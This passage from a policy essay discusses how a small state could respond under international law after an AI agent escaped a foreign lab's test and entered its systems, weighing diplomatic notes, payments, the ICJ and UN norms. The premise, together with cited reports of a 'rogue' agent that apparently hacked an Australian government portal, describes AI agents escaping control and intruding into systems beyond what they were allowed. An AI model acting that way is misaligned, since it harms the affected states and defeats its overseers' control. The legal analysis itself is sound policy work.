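The government could begin with a diplomatic note to the home state. The note would give the dates and affected systems, and ask the home state to have the transcripts preserved, explain what had changed in the lab's tests and help with the repair costs. It needn't accuse anyone of breaking international law. In a 2021 statement, the United States rejects a general duty of due diligence but says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". Washington's own policy therefore calls for a response to such a note. The note would also show that Washington knew of the harm by a certain date, which could matter if another agent escaped from the same lab.

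A public protest is easy to make, but its effect depends on who makes it. After the Medicare portal intrusion, the Australian prime minister spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the late notification unacceptable and that a task force was investigating. The president of a small West African state might wait longer to speak with the chief executive. A protest is also risky if the facts are uncertain, and the African Union's position puts the burden of proof on the state that makes the accusation.

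States may negotiate a payment without agreeing on the law. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew later died. The United States paid Japan $2 million the next year without accepting legal liability. The government institute's accident is far smaller, but it is also a state test that went further than planned. A payment on the same terms would let Britain keep its view of sovereignty, and the imagined company's repair bill would be trivial for a government.

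Going to court is much less promising. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Britain still accepts it, but not for disputes with present or former members of the Commonwealth, which rules out suits by The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria and, since 2022, Togo. Guinea-Bissau has accepted the court's jurisdiction and was never in the Commonwealth, so it could in principle sue Britain, but it has no national CSIRT to help gather the evidence.

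The victim state can't legally break into the lab's servers to get the transcripts. The African Union's position rejects even harmless enforcement on another state's territory. It leaves open whether states may use countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures would be unwise anyway for a small state that relies on American cloud services and British aid.

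A state can raise the incident in UN talks on cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG* records that the African Union submitted its common position to an earlier set of these talks. Those ended in 2025, and a permanent forum was due to replace them in 2026. States there could agree on a voluntary norm that a home state should pass on notice when a test agent harms someone abroad. Such a norm would be easier to agree on than a treaty, and it would at least help future victims find out about the harm.

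A more ambitious state could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, led a campaign for one on climate change and got it in July 2025, nearly four years after announcing the plan. The African Union's members hold more than a quarter of the Assembly's votes, so they would start with far more support than Vanuatu had on its own.

They would have to act together, though. Chatham House warns that African governments are divided in their cyber diplomacy, with some closer to China and Russia and others to the West. An incident involving a British institute or an American lab could easily expose that division. The Union might find it easier to agree to request notice and transcripts than to condemn the home state. Those records would be useful to any member whose companies' systems an agent had entered.
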